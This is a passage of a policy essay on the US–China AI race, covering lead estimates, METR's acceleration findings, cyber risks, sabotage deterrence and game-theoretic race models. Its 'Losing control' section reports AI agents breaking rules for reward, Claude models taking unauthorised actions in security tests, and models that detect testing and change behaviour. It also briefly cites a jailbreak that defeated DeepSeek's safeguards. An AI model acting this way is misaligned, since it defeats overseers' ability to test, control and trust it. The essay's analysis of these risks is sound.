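| 24 months | 4 years | 20 years | 80 years |

With a six-month lead, military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as usual to reproduce the gap of the Gulf War.

Faster progress does not by itself make the lead longer. If China goes through the same acceleration six months later, it stays six months behind, although the difference in capability at any moment becomes larger. The lead in time grows only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same level. For two countries that each advance at a steady pace, it grows every year by

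12 × (1 − follower's pace / leader's pace) months.

If China moved at three quarters of the American pace, a six-month lead would grow to 12 months after two years. The United States would have to move four times as fast as China to extend the lead to 24 months in the same time. A 24-month lead is the top of the range that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

The best evidence on the pace of a leading developer comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as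 they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI assistance alone had raised the pace by roughly 70%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, they judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

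The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than deciding what to research. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it relies on most. Anthropic said this was to avoid accelerating other developers.

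The tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much it can speed up research as a whole. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take half as long. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90% of the work. On the same simple assumptions, the gain of roughly 70% at Anthropic would mean that AI does about 40% of the work.

METR's figures describe one American company and do not show how much Chinese research has sped up. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese developers use American models in their own research, and lists this as one way they might stay close behind in 2028. A leader that sells its best model to everyone also speeds up its rivals' research. The lead is most likely to compound if American companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them and have far more compute to run them on. Both conditions seem to hold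 now, so the American lead could plausibly grow, but nobody has shown that it will grow fast enough to become decisive.

### Why an authoritarian lead would be worse

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, such as police to watch suspects and soldiers to fire on crowds, and those people may refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit, because software can read every message and machines can enforce orders. China has already used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control people in Xinjiang, and it has exported such technology to other autocracies. Aschenbrenner argues that an obedient robotic army and nearly perfect lie detection could end the threat of coups and uprisings and make a dictatorship permanent.

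Aschenbrenner says that nobody knows what the right values are, so he trusts systems that let people argue, experiment and correct mistakes. A permanent dictatorship would end that process. His case for American leadership does not depend on American values being better, and it has force even for readers who dislike much of what the United States does, since Americans can vote out a government that misuses AI.

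Anthropic also thinks that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. CAISI found that one of DeepSeek's models, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. This is good evidence that the model's safeguards were weak, but it supports the case for US leadership only indirectly, because an authoritarian government could require its laboratories to be careful and a democratic one could choose not to.

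The more serious difficulty is that AI could also concentrate power inside the United States. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. If robots that never refuse an order would make a Chinese dictator safer, they would do the same for an American president who wanted to stay in office illegally. Fearon likewise sees little sense in racing to acquire AI with godlike powers, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

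Amodei largely accepts the problem and does not trust companies with such power either. He proposes that judges or a legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that the government should never use fully autonomous weapons against Americans. He would also stop the authorities from buying people's data in bulk to get around privacy protections. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. Companies would need checks too, and he gives one example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

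These are sensible proposals, but Amodei himself complains that Congress takes years to act while AI changes within months. The premise is true of the two countries today. China has no independent courts or opposition parties that could stop its leaders from using AI for repression, and the United States has both. How long this difference lasts depends partly on whether Americans pass such protections before the technology is ready, and a larger lead over China would not help them do so.

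### Keeping the lead and using it well

The case that the United States can stay ahead rests mainly on chips. Chhabra told senators that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that their makers produced far more of them, probably about 100 times as many. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected electricity and construction to limit the largest data centres, which would have favoured China. So far, though, China's developers have complained mostly about a shortage of chips.

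Espionage could undo much of this advantage. Aschenbrenner warned that American laboratories had such poor security that China could easily steal their methods, and that a person could explain the essential ones in an hour-long call. China could also steal a model's weights and skip the training. If the stolen model could do AI research, China could use it to start its own cycle of self-improvement. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues conclude for this reason that any lead would be short-lived.

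Even if China stole an American model, it would still have fewer chips to run it on, and so could run fewer copies for research or hacking. Amodei wants the law to require strong protection of model weights, regular tests in which experts try to break in, and cooperation with the government against major attackers. Without such protection, export controls would preserve the US advantage in hardware while theft eroded its advantage in models.

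The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the United States would use its lead acceptably. Aschenbrenner compares his proposed deal with the early nuclear age, when the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear power to countries that agreed not to build bombs. He also expects a lead to leave time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues argue that, for the plan to work, China would have to wait quietly while its rival gained a decisive advantage, and then either accept American terms or lose to American force without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to want a safety agreement, and in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

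Amodei's coalition would reduce some of these problems. Its members would keep full authority over their own affairs, and countries could join by meeting its standards. A group of democracies might also restrain an American government that abused its position. But the United States and a few partners would control the chips, so the members with the least AI would have little to bargain with. The proposal makes the United States more likely to use its position acceptably, but it gives no one outside the US government the power to require this.

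Many people who argue for US leadership would profit from it. The legal and security publication Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models, loses business when others distil its models, and sells AI to the government. Chhabra's testimony asked Washington to restrict Chinese rivals and to bring products from all the leading American laboratories into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats.

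A financial interest does not make an argument false, and not all of Anthropic's interests favour the positions it takes. In September 2025 it gave up potential customers by barring companies majority-owned by firms from China and other restricted regions, wherever those companies are based. It also asks for mandatory testing of its own models. Chip designers, who make money when controls are loose, have a financial interest too. These interests are a reason to rely most on claims that outsiders can check, such as those about China's use of surveillance in Xinjiang or CAISI's tests of DeepSeek. Anthropic's forecast that 2026 offers a unique chance to secure a lasting lead deserves more suspicion, because outsiders cannot check it and it supports immediate action in the company's favour.

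### If China had had Mythos first

Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find flaws in software without human help and chain several of them together. One flaw might let an attacker run a harmless-looking program on a computer, a second might let that program escape its restrictions, and a third might give it control of the machine. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

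In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. If an attacker had been the only one with the model, they could have found many of those bugs before anyone else knew about them.

China's hackers would probably have used most of these software flaws quietly. Every attack risks revealing the flaw it uses, which developers can then fix, so the best flaws are worth saving. The hackers could have read government and company email, or stolen the weights of American AI models, turning a lead in hacking into a broader one. They could also have hidden in the computers that run power grids, ports and telephone networks, ready to disrupt them during a crisis over Taiwan. Fearon thinks a one-sided ability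 to disable an enemy's communications and command systems could make conventional attacks much more effective in the short run, though he doesn't know whether such an ability is realistic.

If American developers had needed six months to build an equal model, American defenders would have had to rely in the meantime on human experts and weaker models, which would have found some of the same flaws but missed others. Once they had their own version, they could have repaired software about as fast as Firefox's developers did. But browsers are an easy case because they update themselves. Hospitals and water companies use old equipment that is hard to update or replace, and some of their systems would have stayed vulnerable for much longer. Repairs also don't remove intruders who are already inside, so some of the access gained during those six months could have lasted for years.

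Several defences would have worked even against unknown flaws. The most important military systems can be air-gapped, meaning physically separate from other networks, and Fearon says that nuclear weapon systems already are to a significant degree. Forces can also keep spare communication links and use printed code tables that hackers cannot reach. He expects the effects of a cyberattack on command systems to be temporary, so to remove America's nuclear forces, China would have had to follow it with a physical attack and face all the difficulties of a first strike. China's commanders also could not have been sure of their own systems, since a failure during an operation might have been an accident or an American trap.

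So first access would have done serious damage, especially if a war over Taiwan had begun within those six months, but it would not have given China a decisive advantage. The example supports the premise that AI shifts power and shows why even a short lead can be valuable, though the value depends on how the leader uses the time. American networks became safer because Anthropic gave the model to defenders before releasing it more widely. Releasing it to everyone at once would have helped attackers too.

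China was in the reverse position in April 2026, when an American company had a model that Chinese defenders lacked. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

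## The case that racing invites catastrophe

Opponents of racing worry about reactions like the Chinese analyst's alarm at Mythos Preview. A government that thinks its rival has gained a powerful weapon may work faster, try to steal the weapon, or use force to stop the rival from building a better one. Rendall and colleagues therefore see three dangers in an American race to superintelligence: China may overtake the United States, the contest may lead to war, and people may lose control of what they have built.

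### Being overtaken

At most one country can win a race, and it may not be the one that started it. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument that adding compute and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. A follower can also distil the leader's models or steal them. On a widely used five-level scale of computer security, only a developer at the top level can withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and they could not have reached level 4 or 5 quickly.

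Better security also has drawbacks. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that isolation and intense surveillance could put off the best researchers, and that gathering a project in one place makes it easier to destroy. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

Recent evidence gives only modest support to the danger that racing will help China overtake the United States. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. The American lead has probably grown since mid-2026, however, and slowing down would also make it easier for China to catch up. Racing makes China more likely to overtake the United States only if it speeds up China more. That could happen, because American companies already spend enormous sums on AI, while Beijing could still order its companies to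 pool their compute. But China's chip shortage would limit the effect of such an order. While the shortage lasts, this is the least convincing of the three dangers.

### How rivalry could lead to war

In a security dilemma, a country's efforts to protect itself make other countries less safe. The others respond in kind, and all may end up worse off even if none wanted to attack. Amodei's coalition is meant to protect democracies, but it would do so by gaining military superiority. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. They cannot be sure that the coalition would use its superiority only for defence.

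A country that expects to be at a rival's mercy in a few years may prefer to fight while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the examples also show that governments can resist the temptation.

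An attack on an AI project could be smaller, and so more tempting. China might hack American data centres or strike them with conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a war game don't face the consequences of a real war.

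Uncertainty about the balance of power makes war more likely, because both sides may expect to win. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, and Rendall and colleagues consider the existing tests imprecise and often wrong. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already hacked its systems. In a crisis, faster weapons would leave leaders less time to find out. Some governments might then let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2024 study that found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in the language models of the time.

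Taiwan is where these fears could most easily combine with an existing dispute. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay, Paul Triolo, a critic of US export controls, imagines Beijing concluding that American companies are close to AGI. Those companies depend on chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so China might move against the island when it otherwise wouldn't. A blockade or invasion could cut off the supply without a strike on US territory. But it would also hurt China's own economy and could still start a war with the United States, so Beijing would have to be very frightened to try it for this reason alone.

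Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that preventive war is likely. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. If Fearon is right that AI cannot disarm a nuclear power, countries also have less to gain from attacking. But governments act on their fears, and in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war over a threatened shift in power. Policymakers are also becoming less likely to dismiss superintelligence now that presidents and chief executives argue about it in public. War over AI still seems unlikely in any given year, but it would become much more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

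In *Racing Toward Clarity* (2025), a chapter in the same volume as Fearon's, Sarah Kreps argues more hopefully that accelerating AGI development could make relations between rival powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who think AGI might be less prone than people to emotion and errors of judgement, which could prevent wars that start from misunderstandings. They add that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. Faster development might also shorten the period in which nobody knows what AI can do.

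These benefits would arrive only once AGI existed and governments trusted its advice, but the temptation to attack would be greatest just before then. Two countries that reached AGI at about the same time might well understand each other better. In a race, however, each country tries to have AGI while the other does not. Kreps's argument therefore supports fast progress shared by both countries better than it supports one country's attempt to leave the other behind.

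### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the fear of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to build superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of it, and can dominate its rivals if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a government that expects sabotage has little reason to start.

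A rival could start the sabotage with covert operations that spoil a training run and, if those failed, move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already close to this situation because such projects are relatively easy to disrupt. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside. Countries would still compete in ordinary AI but cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

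Critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out changes he thinks the proposal needs to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). *Against racing to AGI* points out that hackers have rarely caused severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between countries that are good at hacking. A superintelligence project would also have strong security and could use its own AI to find and repair flaws.

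If hacking failed, only missiles would be left. Rendall and colleagues question whether a government would strike a nuclear power over AI, citing Wildeford and Delaney and a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. If a government would not strike, the threat deters nobody, but if it would, a mistake could be disastrous. *Against racing to AGI* describes a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a powerful model in a hidden data centre and fires missiles at it.

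There is also no obvious line that a country must not cross. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run for superintelligence may look much like one for a commercial model. Deterrence works only if both governments recognise the forbidden activity and believe that the other would attack over it. Better algorithms also make a project easier to hide by reducing the compute it needs.

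Sabotage could still delay a dangerous project in an emergency and give people time to make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. But to last, MAIM would require a lot of openness and good judgement from governments that are threatening to attack each other, and governments capable of that might do better to agree on limits.

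### Losing control

Racing could increase the risk of losing control even if every developer wanted to be careful. *Against racing to AGI* observes that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level of capability. Competition also draws researchers and compute away from safety work.

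Speed also makes safety tests less useful, because a test that finds a dangerous tendency helps only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race has a strong reason to carry on. With many developers, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The real chance would be lower if the companies shared their findings, but racing encourages secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study illustrate.

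Supporters of fast development are right that safety research needs powerful models. A method that works on a weak model may not work on a much stronger one, and strong models may help with the research. These are reasons to build capable models at some stage, but they do not justify spending less time with each one. Alignment also does not remove every danger. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a small group could use perfectly obedient AI to seize power, and that people could gradually hand so many decisions to such systems that nobody remained in charge.

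Experts were divided about misalignment before the latest models appeared. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In a review published the same year, Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

In the summer of 2026, the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face added more direct evidence that AI agents will knowingly break rules to earn a reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The company blames weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The cases show that these tendencies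 exist, but not how often they would lead to such actions in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

A month after the first of those reports, Anthropic still judged the overall danger to be low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It also lists several ways this could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. The first possibility is serious because, as Rendall and colleagues report, frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

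Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

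The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. In a separate review, METR also agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research.

This is the best evidence for the danger of racing, even though its conclusion about current models is reassuring. If the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are still limited, every advance in capability removes some of that safety, and the advances have been speeding up. Better alignment training and monitoring could make up for the loss only if they improved at least as quickly, and METR's reviewers were not persuaded that existing methods were good enough even for July's models.

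The strongest reply is that somebody will build more capable models anyway, so a careful developer should be ahead of a careless one. That would be a good reason to keep a lead if the careful developer stayed careful under pressure. It is also a reason to share safety research with China because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, no country gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

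### The Manhattan trap

Many people who want to race accept that it is dangerous but think that losing would be worse. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* to show that this position undermines itself. They accept the assumptions behind the race and work out what else follows from them:

1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. Without this assumption, coming second would be tolerable.
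2. Governments understand the prize and put their own survival first. Otherwise, China would have no reason to race and the United States would have no need to beat it.
3. The advantage can be decisive only if superintelligence brings a sudden leap in military power. During a gradual rise, rivals could keep up or intervene.
4. China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its survival and might attack it.
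5. A sudden leap would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control.
6. If the United States did keep control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

The fourth step has three possible exceptions. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win the race. In that case the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

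Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race. They illustrate this with made-up scores. From the American side, the scores are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that China holds back. The United States can expect 10p points if it also holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, if it races. Holding back is better when

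10p > p + 1, so when p > 1/9.

On these numbers, an 11% chance that China would hold back is enough to justify the United States doing the same, so inspectors would not need to detect every violation. But this threshold depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back alone. If that outcome scored −20 instead of 0, the United States would need to be at least 72% confident that China would hold back. A score of 0 seems too mild for a country at its enemy's mercy, unless a race between the two would be almost as bad. The fourth, fifth and sixth steps are supposed to show that it would be.

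*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the problem mathematically and argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

A defender of racing should reject the first assumption, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Without that advantage, much of the trap disappears, because China would have less reason to attack, American leaders would have less power to abuse, and progress might be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes. Rejecting the second assumption does not help, because if China did not understand superintelligence, it would not be competing for it. Denying that superintelligence is hard to control would answer only the fifth step and leave the risks of war and tyranny.

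The defender would then also have to give up the case for accepting a serious risk of catastrophe to avoid coming second, because a country can recover from coming second if AI brings large but limited advantages. This weaker assumption about AI fits the evidence on nuclear deterrence better, and it still supports keeping a lead. Katzke and Futerman likewise object only to a race for superintelligence, not to the United States preserving a general technological advantage over China.

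China could act on the belief that AI will give one country a decisive advantage even if that belief is wrong, and American politicians and executives keep telling it that whoever wins AI will win everything.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, calls the race narrative *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The danger is that China may come to believe that the United States is racing and will never agree to stop. China would then have a reason to race too, and the Americans who predicted a Chinese race would seem to have been right.

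*Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that no such race had yet begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers still published their weights. Some of this has since changed, and secrecy has increased. But it is hard to say how much American talk has influenced China, which had its own reasons to want better AI and set its goal of leading the world in the field in 2017. According to the Cairo Review, Amodei warned in the same year that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

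The obvious objection is that a country that holds back gives the other the lead. If China is certain to race whatever the United States does, American restraint only makes an American defeat more likely. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case in *Against racing to AGI*, because they think that no country is certain to race and that each can influence the other.

They give a country 3 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They say that racing is therefore no longer the dominant strategy. But unless a country's choice influences its rival's, racing is still at least as good as holding back, because it scores the same if the rival holds back and one point more if the rival races.

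The result changes if restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Let r be the chance that China races if the United States holds back, and R the chance that it does so if the United States races. Holding back is better when

3 × (1 − r) > 3 − 2R, so when r < 2R/3.

On these scores, restraint is the better choice for America only if it reduces the chance that China races by more than a third. If China were 90% likely to race against a racing America, it would have to be less than 60% likely to race against a restrained one. The scores are only illustrative, and they would favour restraint more strongly if racing alone were also very dangerous. But supporters of restraint still have to explain how it would change Chinese behaviour by that much. Talking less about victory would probably not be enough, but an agreement that each country could verify would have a better chance.

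### China as a reason to deregulate

The idea of a race has already influenced American law-making. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but it did not become law. Earlier that year, in February, Vice President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In March, OpenAI had told the government that the United States faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

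Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Under it, a country would give up safety rules to reach AI dominance faster. Abiri argues that this trade makes sense only if three claims are true, and he rejects all of them. The claims are that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down, and that the lead adds more to national security than giving up the rules takes away.

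His strongest argument is about security. Weak rules expose Americans to the same hackers and propagandists that the race is meant to defeat, and could eventually help terrorists make biological weapons. A faster American model does not protect anyone from these dangers if an enemy can use it. His doubts about a lasting lead were more convincing in 2025, when the gap was closing, than they are now. He is least persuasive when he suggests that good regulation often speeds up innovation. He compares AI with the car industry, where environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. But those standards rewarded companies for inventing a different product, while some AI safety rules would delay developers.

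A safety rule may still reduce the American lead only slightly. If a safety test delays the release of every American model by a month but does not slow the research behind it, a six-month lead shrinks to five months and then stays there. A rule that slows the research itself keeps shrinking the lead for as long as it applies, unless China slows down too. Competition with China is therefore a much better argument against rules that slow research than against rules that only delay releases.

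## Whether a larger lead makes caution affordable

A country with a two-week lead in AI may skip a month-long safety test that it could run with little worry if it were two years ahead. If close races are the most dangerous kind, a larger American lead could both protect democracies and reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is part of Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company expects that if Chinese laboratories catch up or stay close behind, companies in both countries will release models faster and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

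*Against racing to AGI* adopts the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's way of describing how a lead could help. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends to the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. Development becomes unsafe when the frontier passes the end of the safety range, so a developer has to track both and hold back in time. A developer may see the danger clearly and still go ahead if its rival is two weeks behind.

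### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar idea mathematically. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

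A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's best level of safety follows in four steps:

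1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a level of safety below s − Δ.
2. If the follower goes just below that level, it wins, and its AI works safely with a probability of almost s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − Δ to it.
3. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works safely with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.
4. So the follower stays behind if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

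The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, and it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

| Leader's capability lead (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A larger lead and less enmity both reduce the risk. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), the follower has nothing to lose and would drop all its precautions to win, so the leader can sacrifice speed for safety only as far as its lead allows. At e = 0.5, the follower would rather let a careful rival win than risk building an unsafe AI itself, and a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

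A lead of Δ = 0.2 is a fifth of the advantage that a team would gain by going from complete safety to no precautions. Δ is roughly the lead in months divided by the months of delay that complete safety adds. If the United States were six months ahead and complete safety added six months, an American developer could be fully safe even against a bitter enemy. If safety added two years instead, Δ would be 0.25 and the risk 75%. Halving the delay therefore reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead.

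### How much the rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about each other. They gave each team a random capability between 0 and μ, where a large μ means skill matters more than risk-taking. If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1. For μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

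| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because no team then learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Taken literally, the results on information are a reason not to publish estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models.

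They depend heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. If one state's capability minus safety is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how decisive an advantage is. With d = 0.2, the stronger state wins 60% of the time if m = 2 and 98% of the time if m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. But unless m is high, a race in which both states know each other's capabilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own. Knowledge can show two states that they are far apart, so that they compete less, or that they are close, so that they cut corners. When luck matters a lot, the calming effect is stronger.

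The first atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay to allow more calculations. The United States went ahead, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

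The AI race may be more decisive than the race for the atomic bomb was. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and developers have improved AI fairly predictably by adding compute. If m is high for AI, the warning about close races in which rivals have good information about each other applies to the United States and China, which can test each other's public models within days of release.

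### When is racing worth the risk?

These models describe what competitors will do. A government also has to decide what it should do, and a rough test can make its judgements explicit. Let k be how bad a rival's lead would be compared with a catastrophe, so that k = 0.5 means half as bad. Racing is the better choice only if

k × (fall in the chance that the rival leads) > rise in the chance of catastrophe.

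Suppose, for illustration, that racing would reduce the chance of a Chinese lead from 50% to 20% and raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. Racing is then better only if k is greater than 5/30, or one-sixth. The table shows how large k must be in other cases.

| Fall in the chance that the rival leads | Catastrophe 1 point likelier | 5 points likelier | 10 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
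| 30 points | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 points | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

When k must exceed 1, racing makes sense only for someone who would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's lead, and few people would. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to end in permanent world dictatorship might put k close to 1, but it should be much lower for anyone who thinks that nuclear deterrence would survive and that a catastrophe could mean human extinction.

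By the same test, a country already well ahead has less reason to race. If the chance of a Chinese lead is only 15% without racing, racing can reduce it by at most 15 points. If racing also raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 points, it is justified only if k exceeds one-third.

In the race model, k is the same quantity as e, because a team loses e if a rival succeeds safely and 1 if there is a disaster. A government that fears its rival more therefore has a stronger reason to race, but if both governments feel that way, the race is also more dangerous. People who argue for racing because a Chinese victory would be terrible are usually describing a world in which China would also take large risks to avoid losing.

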